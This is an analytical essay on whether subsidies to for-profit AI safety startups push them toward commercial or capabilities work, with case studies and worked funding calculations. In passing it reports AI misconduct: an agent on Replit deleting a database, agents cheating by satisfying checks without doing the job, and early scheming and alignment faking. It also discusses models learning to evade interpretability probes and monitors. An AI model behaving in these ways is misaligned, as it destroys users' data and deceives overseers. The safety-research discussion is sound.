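The commercial banks may have served better-off people from the start, so these comparisons don't show that lenders abandoned poor customers once they had investors. Average loan size can also rise while a lender keeps all its poor customers. If a lender with 10,000 poor borrowers who each owe $200 adds 5,000 shopkeepers who each owe $1,500, its average loan rises from $200 to about $633. A donor could similarly misread a drop in a startup's safety share if the company added unrelated commercial work but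 did as much safety research as before.

Microfinance subsidies did not reliably go to the lenders with the poorest customers. *The Microfinance Business Model* uses data on 1,335 institutions from 2005 to 2009 and finds an average subsidy of 13 cents per dollar lent. At that rate, a $200 loan carries a $26 subsidy and a $1,500 loan carries $195. Commercial microfinance banks, which made larger loans, received much more subsidy per borrower than typical nonprofit lenders.

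According to the World Bank's account of the research, lenders that served more women did not reliably get more subsidy per borrower, after adjusting for differences such as size and age. Lenders relied less on subsidies as they got older, but many older ones still relied on them heavily. So a safety donor shouldn't assume that a startup will stop needing subsidies once it has customers, or that the startup that needs the most money does the most for safety.

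Evidence from health care is mixed too. According to Glaeser and Shleifer, some studies had trouble finding any difference in observable quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. They argue that this is to be expected, because the two differ mainly in aspects of care that are hard to write into a contract and hard for researchers to measure. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to disprove. They also cite Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes appeared to use more sedatives, a cheap way to keep residents calm, than nonprofit ones did.

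In the 1990s, many American nonprofit hospitals became for-profit when insurers put pressure on their revenue. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which low profits make a founder more likely to choose a nonprofit. They suggest that doctors had supported nonprofit status because hospitals spent their surpluses on pay, research and other things doctors wanted, and that doctors had less reason to defend it once the surpluses shrank. Similarly, the staff of a safety nonprofit could be happy for it to become a company once donations no longer pay for the research they want to do.

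### The arguments over for-profit safety organizations

Eric Ho, who had co-founded a recruiting company, published a list of possible businesses, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, in 2023. He guessed from comparisons with finance and cybersecurity that risk and compliance would account for a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of all AI spending. Startups could begin with customers' immediate safety problems and take on long-term risks later.

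Some of the work on the list would be ordinary. Ho expected companies to use monitoring products mostly to look for mundane behaviour. Another idea was to automate work such as recruiters' phone interviews and do the safety research needed to make the product trustworthy. Ho thought the main difficulty would be finding a business whose success really depended on safety research.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied that such a company could go wrong in two ways. It might sell a product only to pay for safety research, then move its best people to the product because it needed the sales to survive. Or it might set out to test the most advanced models, find that only a few developers build them, and turn to the many businesses willing to pay for tests of ordinary systems. He found the pull of investors, status and growth "much more tangible" than the pull of safety. Each step would be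 easy to justify at the time, and the company would soon have investors and staff who had joined only for the product.

An adviser on AI safety careers similarly argues that having to please funders distorts a nonprofit's work only slightly, because the funders usually want to improve the world too. Having to please customers distorts a company's work far more, because customers want their own lives to get better immediately. The adviser recommends trying a nonprofit first and considering a company if the few funders that could pay for the work turn it down.

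Another reader replied to Hobbhahn that people would of course do better safety research if they didn't have to worry about profit, but many had no other source of money. The reader asked whether they should take a day job and do alignment research at night. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because philanthropic funding has since grown quickly and fewer good projects should have to choose between selling something and giving up.

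In its case for startups, BlueDot argues that a nonprofit research organization can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers, without producing anything that people use. Its staff may also chase prestigious publications, or its leaders may pursue growth for its own sake. A company working on the wrong thing finds out much sooner, because customers don't buy its product. BlueDot therefore thinks that moving away from the original mission is often good if that mission was a bad idea.

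Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports part of this argument, because grantmakers also reward what they can see, and a paper at a well-known conference is much easier to see than a reduction in the risk of disaster. A nonprofit researcher may neglect an important problem that won't produce a publishable paper, just as a startup neglects one that nobody will pay to solve.

But sales show what customers want, and customers may know very little about the gravest risks. Some advocates of "alignment-driven startups" admit that founders who rely on customers learn about society's view of reality rather than reality. They think relying on customers is often still worthwhile, because the whole alignment problem may be too big for researchers to tell whether they are making progress. A company that sells a monitor will learn if the monitor crashes or raises too many false alarms, but it won't learn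 from sales whether the monitor would catch an AI system trying to deceive it.

Some supporters would let a company change direction first and return to safety later. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's case for safety products, one reader pointed out that many successful startups find their market only after changing their plans. A founder could build whatever customers want, then use the money and larger team a year later to build a second product that does more for safety. This is possible, but Hobbhahn's earlier worry still applies. The company will have to divide its engineers between the second product and one that already makes money, and some of its investors will have come only for the product that makes money.

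### How closely customers' problems match extreme risks

Hobbhahn now leads a public benefit corporation and argues for safety products, but he has kept the main condition he set out in 2023, that founders must make sure their business model favours the work that improves safety most. He still thinks safety products are "an actively bad idea" when the market pulls a company towards less useful work. He now believes that market demand and safety favour nearly the same work in a few areas, most clearly in monitoring AI systems.

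Hobbhahn changed his assessment partly because AI systems began to misbehave in ways that researchers had predicted. Since late 2024, researchers have seen early forms of scheming and of models pretending to share their developers' aims. Ordinary customers have had related problems, such as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. He thinks a company can use what it learns from these common failures to address rarer and more dangerous ones.

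Hobbhahn's argument depends on future systems being similar enough to today's that methods developed now will still be useful. He expects AI that can automate AI research to be a larger version of current systems, with some additional breakthroughs. He says that people who don't believe this, for example because they think safety first needs a theoretical breakthrough, shouldn't accept his argument. The computer-science results of 2026 show how quickly AI can now produce unexpected ideas, which makes it harder to be sure that later systems will resemble current ones.

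The problems that customers pay to solve also have to be similar enough to the dangerous ones. Many businesses want to stop their AI systems from leaking private data, but far fewer need to know whether a frontier developer's agents are secretly working against the developer. Hobbhahn agrees that many commercial and extreme problems don't overlap, and wrote in 2025 that his expectations about monitoring had not yet been verified in practice.

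A startup can partly test whether its work for customers also helps with more dangerous problems. Suppose that over a year its monitor goes from catching 70 percent of customers' ordinary failures to catching 90 percent. The startup also tries the old and new versions on agents instructed to sabotage a task and hide the evidence. If the old version catches 40 percent of the sabotage and the new one catches 65 percent, the work for customers has probably helped with the more dangerous problem. If the new one catches only 42 percent, customers have paid for a better product that does little more against sabotage. The test can't show how the monitor would do against much more capable systems, but it is better evidence than sales.

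Even a weak connection could matter if a company grows large enough. Suppose a $1 million grant allows a company to start and raise another $4 million that would not otherwise have gone to safety. The company spends $0.5 million on research into extreme risks and $4.5 million on its product. Let *g* be how much a dollar of product work does about extreme risks, compared with a dollar of good research. It can be negative, because the product may also make AI more capable. The company's total contribution, in millions of dollars of good research, is 0.5 + 4.5*g*:

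| Value of a dollar of product work (*g*) | Total contribution |
|---|---|
| −$0.10 | $0.05M |
| $0 | $0.50M |
| $0.10 | $0.95M |
| $0.30 | $1.85M |

If the donor gave the $1 million to a nonprofit and 80 percent of its work were useful, the donation would produce $0.8 million of useful work. The company would do more good than that if each dollar it spent on product work were worth more than about 7 cents of good research. If BlueDot is right about nonprofits and only 40 percent of the work were useful, the company would do more good than the nonprofit even if its product did nothing to reduce extreme risks. But if each dollar of product work did 10 cents of harm, that harm would cancel nine-tenths of the good done by the company's research.

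## What safety companies did after they were funded

Commercial pressure gives a safety startup reasons to change its work, but many startups sell much the same thing for years. Research on ordinary startups gives a rough idea of how often they change what they sell. The histories of individual AI safety companies show how a company's work changes and how much safety research survives, but not how common these changes are.

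### How often ordinary startups change business

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, compared the early business plans of 50 venture-backed companies with the documents they filed when they went public and, for 32 of them, with an annual report from about three years later. At the time of the plan, the median company was 23 months old and had no revenue. Only one of the 50 later changed its core business. Most of them went public around the technology boom of the late 1990s, so the researchers also examined the nonfinancial startups that went public in 2004 and found that 7.5 percent had changed business.

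The people in charge changed much more often. When the 50 companies went public, 72 percent of their chief executives had held the job since the business plan, and by the later annual report only 44 percent had. A donor who backs a safety startup because of its founder may well find someone else running it six years later, even if the product is the same.

These figures depend on a narrow definition of change. A company counted as having changed its business only if it offered markedly different products or sold to completely different customers. The 31 of 50 companies that broadened or narrowed their business counted as stable. One of them planned a system for tiny internet payments, but by the time it went public it was selling direct marketing and advertising, with cash rewards for consumers. Kaplan and colleagues classed this as broadening. By the same standard, a safety company could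 add a large capabilities business and still count as stable, even if its safety share fell from 90 to 30 percent.

The sample also contains only companies successful enough to go public. Suppose 30 of 100 startups change business. If one of those 30 and ten of the other 70 go public, a study of the public companies would find that 9 percent had changed business, when the true figure is 30 percent. The sample could instead overstate the share if changing business saves struggling companies. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on startups that failed, stayed private or sold themselves to another company before going public.

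They cite an earlier study by Bhide of 100 fast-growing companies, many of which did little planning before they started and then adjusted their first idea. Safety startups often receive grants at this early stage. The few companies in the 2004 group that changed business also typically did so early, about seven years before going public. The study's low rates of changing business are therefore reassuring mainly about companies with a settled plan, and a two-person startup with its first grant may not have one.

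### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research started in 2023 as a nonprofit project that tested frontier models for dangerous behaviour, especially scheming. Open Philanthropy was among its funders. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, and becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its tests and research to outgrow what a nonprofit could meet. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with monitors for coding agents.

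In 2023, Apollo had publicly raised the possibility of becoming a company, and it says it was open about this with the foundations that funded it. Donors had paid for research that the new company wanted to use, and taking it for free would have turned their donations into a gift to the company's shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo did not disclose the price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example on the science of scheming, but the details were still undecided in January.

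If the valuation was fair, the charity was paid what its research was worth. But a small research group's most valuable assets are probably its staff and its working relationships with AI developers, which a nonprofit can't sell. A donor who paid for three years of hiring and reputation-building may have helped the company in ways that a valuation of intellectual property wouldn't include.

Fifty Years led Apollo's first investment round, with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic and the Safe AI Fund also investing. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted, so if Macroscopic had stayed out, another investor would probably have taken its place and Apollo would have had the same amount to spend. The mission-driven investors may still have made a difference as owners, since a company with sympathetic shareholders should find it easier to turn down profitable work that does little for safety.

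Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, which gave him a third of the votes, and two mission directors on a six-seat board would have the same share. They can object to a change of course and make sure the rest of the board discusses it, but they can't block it with their votes alone.

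Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that tests of current models had become the second priority within its scheming research. The first was now to find out whether future models will have bad aims by default, and whether training can remove them. Apollo's stated reason is scientific, namely that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Commercial pressure seems unlikely to explain the change, because Apollo made its name with tests, developers pay for them, and few customers are likely to want the new research more.

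The same update introduces Watcher, a product that blocks coding agents' harmful actions in real time and helps companies analyse past failures. Its developers work with researchers who plan to publish their findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitors. Apollo's policy staff were opening an office in Washington. In the autumn, Marius Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate about scheming, and Apollo published proposals for giving outside evaluators deep and lasting access to frontier developers.

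Apollo therefore still does a good deal of the research its donors used to pay for, and philanthropists still fund some of it. Its publications don't show how its staff divide their time between that research and Watcher. Apollo had also been a company for less than a year and had recently raised money from investors. Keeping up the research will be harder if Watcher sells well and needs more engineers, or if it sells badly and Apollo has to save money.

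### Luthien and the incubator's condition

Luthien, a small organization that builds safety tools for coding agents, soon followed Apollo in becoming a for-profit. It was a nonprofit when it joined the January 2026 batch of Seldon Lab, which requires a for-profit structure. Its two founders also thought that grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and they were still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

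Here a programme meant to support safety was one of the reasons the founders converted their nonprofit into a for-profit company. They might have converted anyway, since they wanted to ship products quickly. But if a donor later found that many of Seldon's companies had once been nonprofits, this would not be evidence of how the market affects safety organizations, because Seldon would not have admitted them as nonprofits.

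Luthien had no intellectual property to transfer, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the PBC. It contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with each grant separately. Its charter allows for a director elected by an outside guardian of the mission, but the founders have put off filling the seat and set no deadline. For now, the main protection is that each of the founders' shares carries seven times the usual votes, so the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares. Investors can't force a change of course while that holds, though the founders could still make one themselves.

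This kind of conversion changes who can own the organization and where it can raise money. It isn't yet a change of course, which here means a lasting shift in what a firm sells or researches. Luthien wanted to build tools for coding agents both before and after the conversion.

### Goodfire moves into training

Goodfire raised venture capital from an early stage. Its chief executive is Eric Ho, whose 2023 list of ideas for for-profit alignment companies appears above. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it would open up the "black box" of AI models. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic also invested. Goodfire's platform, Ember, would give customers direct access to a model's internal workings so they could understand and correct its behaviour and improve its performance.

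In February 2026, Goodfire announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it said it was beginning to put more effort into how models learn. It had used interpretability in training to halve how often a language model made things up. It had also found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another company.

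Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explains the company's new approach in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* using the example of a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang. Ordinary training improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training step into parts that people can understand, so that a developer can keep the mathematics and leave out the slang. This could also let a developer keep a useful skill while leaving out a tendency to deceive that the model would otherwise learn from the same examples.

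### The dispute over training on a detector

Many safety researchers are wary of this kind of training. An interpretability researcher can build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is making something up. If developers then train the model to avoid triggering the probe, the model may learn to make things up in a way the probe doesn't detect.

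Suppose a model makes 100 false statements in a test and a probe flags 90 of them. After training, the probe flags only five. The model may now make six false statements, or it may make 80, most of which the probe misses. The developer can't tell from the probe which is true, but can find out by checking the statements against the facts. If the probe is meant to detect hidden aims instead, there may be nothing to check against, and training could then destroy the only warning the developer had.

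McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. Goodfire got better results by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. The model being trained can't rearrange the copy's internal activity, so it can increase its reward only by producing different text. In Goodfire's experiments, this approach kept working over billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the probe still worked on the trained model afterwards.

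That is good evidence about false statements, at least over the amount of training Goodfire tried, but much weaker evidence about deception. A capable model could perhaps learn to write text that also misleads the frozen copy, and nobody could rule this out by looking up the facts.

Some researchers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hope to use interpretability as a final test of models trained without it. Critics' second worry is that this test would no longer be independent if developers trained on the same tools, even if the probe kept working. McGrath calls this "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools need to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release can be slow and thorough.

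McGrath recognizes a weakness in this answer. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one tool might evade others. He considers all the possible solutions hypothetical and thinks they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. He told critics he would endorse the technique in such a run only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem.

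One of those critics thought measuring the size of the effect would be valuable science, but that a company under pressure to sell the technique was badly placed to do it. The critic also asked whether frontier developers would become Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely, because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could copy the method instead of buying it. He would not rule out selling to them, because some of Goodfire's tools, such as monitors for models in use, seemed harmless. The critic replied that a developer could avoid most of these obstacles by buying the company.

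The plan also includes work that fits the definition of capabilities work. McGrath expects the method to help models learn more from fewer examples and gain much more from additional computing power than they do now. If he is right, developers who want only better products will have a reason to adopt it. But Goodfire has kept up its safety research, including work published in June 2026 on detecting when a model recognizes it is being tested. The change is less abrupt than it looks, because the 2025 announcement already promised new ways to train models and improve their performance.

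### Patronus AI goes from tests to training grounds

Two former Meta researchers, Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, started Patronus AI in 2023. According to VentureBeat, the company first helped businesses find invented facts and safety problems in the output of AI models. After raising $20 million from investors including Lightspeed Venture Partners and Datadog, it launched a new line of products, simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn by trial and error.

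Tests of agents can also be used to train them, and Patronus built its new business on such training. Qian told VentureBeat that "benchmarks have become environments". The company's software adjusts the difficulty of tasks as an agent improves. Patronus reports that training in its environments raised agents' completion rates by 10 to 20 percent in areas such as software engineering and financial analysis. Its revenue grew fifteenfold in a year, largely because of the new product.

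Patronus AI raised $50 million in its next round, in June 2026, bringing its total to $70 million, according to The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026). One investor said virtually every frontier developer was now a customer. He also praised the company's ability to spot agents that cheat by satisfying a check without doing the job.

Patronus is the clearest case here of a company that moved from mostly finding faults in AI systems to making them more capable. It still does some of the earlier work, and an environment that punishes cheating may produce more honest agents. But customers rushed to buy better performance. By Kaplan and colleagues' definition, Patronus might still count as a stable company that broadened its business, since it builds on the same expertise and sells to some of the same kinds of customer.

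Neither article names a philanthropist among Patronus's investors, so the company's history can't show what a subsidy does. It does show that any company good at testing agents has a commercial opportunity, including one that a donor helped to start. Kourabi and Patel found many other companies selling such environments, so others have evidently seen the same opportunity.

### Conjecture's four years

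Conjecture launched in London in April 2022 to carry out and expand alignment research (Conjecture, 2022). Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the founders of Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to AI safety. The three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, kept complete control of the company. They thought a business with products could raise money faster than a nonprofit and give researchers years of security.

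At first it was not clear what those products would be. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the company's launch announcement, mentions useful models, interpretability services or some other software. The founders wrote that they did not intend to push the capabilities frontier and did not think they would need to do so to make a profit. They said separate teams would build the products so that alignment researchers could get on with their own work. They added that the plan depended on circumstances and would change if philanthropists provided $200 million a year for alignment research.

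Conjecture's early research covered interpretability and the theory of how language models behave. *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) set out a new main direction. The company wanted to build AI from parts that people can understand, and to have it reason in roughly human ways and stay within known limits, instead of training ever larger systems that nobody understands. Several interpretability researchers left after the change. Around the same time, Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription tool, and outside critics estimated that about a third of its staff worked on products.

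Those critics also believed that Conjecture had relied more on venture investors because philanthropists turned down most of its funding requests. Conjecture rejected their overall assessment as unbalanced and partly out of date. But if the critics were right about the funding, a lack of subsidy contributed to the company's commercial turn, and a donor who looks only at funded companies would miss such cases.

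It is hard to say whether cognitive emulation was safety work. Conjecture first presented it as a slower but safer path to advanced AI, and later, in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, as a way to automate "real workflows" with reliable components. If the approach had worked, it could have replaced more dangerous systems, or customers could have used it alongside them. Conjecture kept many technical details secret to avoid helping other developers. This limited capability spillovers but made it hard for outsiders to judge the research.

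According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture neither became a capabilities business nor lasted as a safety company. Its best-known founder, however, kept working against the risks that had led him to start it. A study that recorded only whether companies survive would miss safety work that people continue elsewhere.

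### Gray Swan's tracker and the companies that were bought

Some companies publish safety results they could have kept for paying customers. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which shows large differences in how often AI agents cheat on tasks. A business can use the results to choose a model without hiring Gray Swan, and developers with poor results have a reason to improve.

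The tracker is also good advertising for Gray Swan, which sells security, so commercial motives may be enough to explain it. The table below leaves it out because it is a single product that had only just appeared, and because it doesn't show whether safety work takes up more or less of the company's budget than before.

Larger companies have bought several businesses that test AI models or protect them from attack. Cisco announced in 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI, Check Point announced one for Lakera, and F5 announced one for CalypsoAI. All four buyers sell security or networking products to other businesses, so they can offer the startups' tools to far more customers than the startups could reach alone.

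A sale can also end research that the new owner doesn't need. Kaplan and colleagues note that buyers generally keep a company's business but often let its managers go. At a safety startup, this would mean keeping the profitable product and losing the people who cared about long-term risks. The four companies sold fairly ordinary security, so their buyers may have had little research on those risks to cut. The loss could be much greater at a company like Apollo, which has both a product that a security company might want and research that few customers pay for.

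Sales of this kind are common enough that a donor should plan for them. Of the 50 companies that Kaplan and colleagues followed, 18 had merged with or sold themselves to another company by May 2006, and seven had gone bankrupt.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sceptics of safety companies usually point to the two largest cases. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop advanced AI to benefit everyone. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined its board. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership, and the influence on safety it brought, to matter more than the extra research. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, raised $1 billion from Microsoft that year, and turned the arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

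Critics say that Open Philanthropy, a safety donor, helped build the company behind ChatGPT and the race that followed. Defenders can reply that OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges before Open Philanthropy gave anything, so the company would probably have grown without the grant. If so, the grant added little to AI capabilities, but it also added little research of any kind, and its value depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, which he left in 2021.

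Later events showed how weak such influence can be. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. A single board member, such as a mission director with one vote in three, has much less power than that board had. The 2017 grant could still have been worthwhile if early advice led OpenAI to hire more safety researchers or publish more of their work, but nobody has measured this.

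Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to study and build safer AI systems. Several of its first investors also fund AI safety as philanthropists, so their money may have been a subsidy. The company's value has since risen enormously, so the investment was also very profitable.

People disagree about whether Anthropic changed course. Critics argue that a company founded for safety now helps drive the AI race. Anthropic reportedly predicted in a 2023 pitch to investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Supporters answer that Anthropic always meant to build frontier models, because it believed researchers have to study the most advanced systems to make them safe. If so, its growth follows the original plan, though that doesn't show the plan was good for the world.

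A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a fifth of the $5.56 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 went to research, and that its later estimate of 6 percent for safety held for the whole quarter. That would be about $67 million of safety work in three months, more than SFF expects to give in all of 2026. The remaining $1,045 million of research spending would be capabilities work. If a dollar of capabilities work does a quarter as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the net result would be equivalent to losing about $194 million of safety work.

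If, without Anthropic, rival developers would have done 90 percent of that capabilities work and none of the safety work, then Anthropic adds only $105 million of capabilities work, and the net gain is about $41 million. Critics can object that rivals would have done some of the safety work too, since Anthropic's founders were already doing it at OpenAI, and that competition from Anthropic made the rivals move faster. The disagreement is mostly about what other companies would have done, which can't be determined from Anthropic's own accounts.

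### The cases side by side

| Company | Main early money | First aim | What changed | Safety work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subsidized** | | | | |
| Apollo Research | Grants | Testing frontier models for scheming | Became a PBC in 2026 and added a monitoring product | Research on scheming, model tests, policy work |
| Luthien | Grants and an incubator | Safety tools for coding agents | Became a PBC in 2026 | Same tools, now as commercial products |
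| OpenAI | Donations, including the 2017 grant | Advanced AI for everyone's benefit | For-profit arm in 2019, then mass-market products | Research on alignment and monitoring |
| **Possibly subsidized** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Investors who also fund AI safety | Studying and building safer AI | Became one of the largest frontier developers | Alignment and interpretability research |
| **Mainly or purely venture-funded** | | | | |
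| Goodfire | Venture investors and Anthropic | Tools for understanding models | More effort on shaping how models learn | Interpretability research, monitors |
| Patronus AI | Venture investors | Finding errors and safety problems | Sells environments for training agents | Detection of cheating and errors |
| Conjecture | Mostly venture investors | Alignment research | New research direction in 2023, closure announced in 2026 | Founder moved to a safety nonprofit |
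| Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, Lakera, CalypsoAI | Mostly venture investors | Testing and protecting AI models | Larger companies agreed to buy them | Security tools within the buyers' products |

Companies in every group moved towards products or capabilities, so a safety company can make that move without a subsidy. The histories of Goodfire and Patronus show what investors and customers reward, but not whether a grant would have sped up, slowed or prevented either company's move.

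The groups also differed at the start, because Apollo, Luthien and OpenAI were nonprofits and the venture-funded firms were already companies. Only the subsidized organizations could convert, so anyone who counted conversions might wrongly blame the subsidies.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

The table doesn't show that most safety companies drift, even though most of the companies in it did, because these companies are well known largely for something that happened to them. A five-person firm that took a grant in 2023 and has sold the same safety tests ever since would attract no articles, and neither would one that closed after eight months.

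The number of startups that changed would also depend on what counts as a change. Of the five startups profiled above, two changed their legal form, two others put more effort into training models, and Conjecture replaced its main research programme. A sceptic could therefore report that all five changed. By the standard of Kaplan and colleagues, perhaps only Conjecture changed its core business, so a supporter could report that almost none did.

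A proper sample would start from a complete list made before the outcomes were known, such as every company in an incubator batch or every applicant to a grant round. Seldon's batches and the 11 organizations in Catalyze Impact's winter programme would be good candidates. Researchers would then follow every organization on the list, including those that closed, merged or stopped answering emails.

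For each company, they would need to record:

- the date, size and terms of every grant and investment, and what the company planned to do before it received them;
- how staff divided their time between safety work, capabilities work and everything else, at the start and then once a year;
- which products brought in revenue, and who bought them;
- changes in legal form, ownership and leadership, kept separate from changes in the work;
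- where the staff went if the company closed or somebody bought it.

Staff time is the most important item, because it would let a donor distinguish a company that has added a product while continuing its research from one that has given up research. People who don't know which companies received grants should classify the work, since a funder will be tempted to see its own grantees as faithful to their mission.

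To learn whether the subsidy caused any shift towards capabilities work, the researchers would have to follow rejected applicants as well as funded companies. If 40 percent of funded companies move towards capabilities within three years, but 55 percent of similar companies without a grant do the same, the grants may have helped founders to resist the shift.

They would also need many more companies than the table contains. Estimating a drift rate of about 30 percent to within ten percentage points would require roughly 80 companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between drift rates of 20 percent in one group and 35 percent in another, they would need nearly 140 companies in each group. Funders that pool their records could agree now to ask every applicant the same questions and to keep asking them for five years.

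## How the form of the subsidy changes what it buys

The terms of a subsidy determine who loses money if the research fails, what the founders gain by finishing it, and whether the funder keeps anything of value if the company turns to capabilities work. A funder can choose these terms even though it can't know what the startup will want to work on in three years.

### Five ways to pay

Besides unrestricted grants, restricted grants and soft equity, a funder can offer a prize, an advance purchase commitment or a service contract. A *prize* goes to whoever achieves a stated result. An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product if someone builds one that meets a stated standard. In a *service contract*, the funder orders specific work, such as a test of a particular model, usually at a fixed price.

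| Form | Who bears the risk of failure | What the firm is rewarded for | How easily money moves to other work | What the funder keeps after a change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | Funder | Winning the next grant | Very easily | Only what the firm has published |
| Restricted grant | Funder | Completing the project | Often easily, because the firm can move its own money | The project's results, and perhaps unspent money |
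| Soft equity | Funder and other shareholders | Raising the company's value | Very easily | Shares |
| Prize or purchase commitment | Firm | Meeting the standard | Freely, but only after the firm delivers | All its money, if nobody has met the standard |
| Service contract | Firm for extra costs, funder for a badly chosen task | Meeting the specification cheaply | Only the profit is free to move | Finished work, and the option of hiring someone else |

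AI safety funders mostly make grants. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered between $50,000 and $5 million for single projects, general support for research organizations, or expenses such as access to frontier models. Money for model access becomes revenue for the developer that sells it, so even a tightly restricted grant can help finance capabilities. The call also listed other sources of money, including SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, and a British government bounty programme for new evaluations.

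Prizes protect the funder's money but are hard for small firms to pursue. Suppose a funder promises $1 million for a monitor that catches 80 percent of AI agents' sabotage in an independent test. A startup with a 30 percent chance of winning can sensibly spend up to $300,000 on the attempt, but it has to find that money first. An established company can do so more easily, and might have built the monitor anyway. A service contract can include an advance, but the funder must know what work it wants before signing, which is feasible for testing a model but very difficult for exploratory research.

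### When a restriction has no effect

Restricting a grant to safety work may not increase how much safety work a company does, even if the donor can check where every dollar went, because the company can move its own money elsewhere. Suppose a firm spends 60 percent of its $2 million budget, or $1.2 million, on safety, and a donor gives it $1 million for safety work only. The firm can use the grant to pay for most of its existing safety work, which frees $1 million of its own money for anything it likes. If it wants to divide its new $3 million budget in the same way as before, it will do $1.8 million of safety work with or without the restriction.

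The restriction forces the firm to do at least as much safety work as the grant pays for, so it has an effect only if the firm would otherwise do less than that. If B is the firm's own budget, s is the share of any budget it would choose to spend on safety, and g is the grant, the restriction matters only when

g > s(B + g), which is the same as g > sB ÷ (1 − s)

For this firm, the grant would have to exceed $3 million. The next table shows what a $1 million grant does for firms with the same budget but different safety shares, assuming the grant doesn't reduce what they raise elsewhere.

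| Safety share | Safety work without a grant | With an unrestricted grant | With a restricted grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.2M | $1.8M | $1.8M |
| 30% | $0.6M | $0.9M | $1.0M |
| 10% | $0.2M | $0.3M | $1.0M |

Restrictions therefore do the most at companies that care least about safety. Those companies also have the most unrelated work that they could relabel.

Moving money takes time in practice, because a researcher who studies deception can't quickly become a salesperson. A startup that has run out of cash has no money of its own to move. A donor can also require the firm to keep its own safety spending at last year's level. If the donor can measure the safety work, the firm in the first row would then have to do $2.2 million of it. But last year's spending is only a rough guide to what the firm would have spent without the grant, because a growing firm might have increased its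 safety work anyway.

### Why a donor might want shares

A donor can try to change what the owners gain from using the money in ways the donor didn't intend, instead of controlling how they spend it. *Investing for Impact* (Chowdhry, Davies and Waters, 2019) studies projects that are good for society but not profitable enough for ordinary investors. If the owners can commit to the socially useful plan, the cheapest solution is a grant just large enough to make up for the missing profit. If they can't, they may take the grant and then follow a more profitable plan.

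For example, a hypothetical project costs $2 million and would earn $1.7 million if the founders concentrate on safety, or $1.9 million if they concentrate on what customers want. The founders will go ahead if they expect at least to break even, but both plans lose money, so neither goes ahead without a subsidy. Breaking a promise to follow the safety plan would cost the founders $80,000 in damage to their reputation.

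| What the donor does | Founders' gain from the safety plan | Founders' gain from the commercial plan | What the founders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$300,000 | −$100,000 | Neither |
| Gives $300,000 at the start | $0 | $120,000 | Commercial plan |
| Pays $1.49M for 70% of the earnings | $0 | −$20,000 | Safety plan |
| Pays $300,000 after the safety plan is complete | $0 | −$180,000 | Safety plan |

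The grant in the second row pays for a commercial product that would not otherwise have existed. In the third row, switching plans would still raise earnings by $200,000, but the founders would get only $60,000 of that, which is less than the harm to their reputation. The donor's 70 percent is worth $1.19 million under the safety plan, so the subsidy is again $300,000. But the donor has to provide almost five times as much money as in the second row and wait to get most of it back.

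Chowdhry and colleagues therefore recommend holding shares only when the social benefit is large. Otherwise, the donor's capital will do more good elsewhere.

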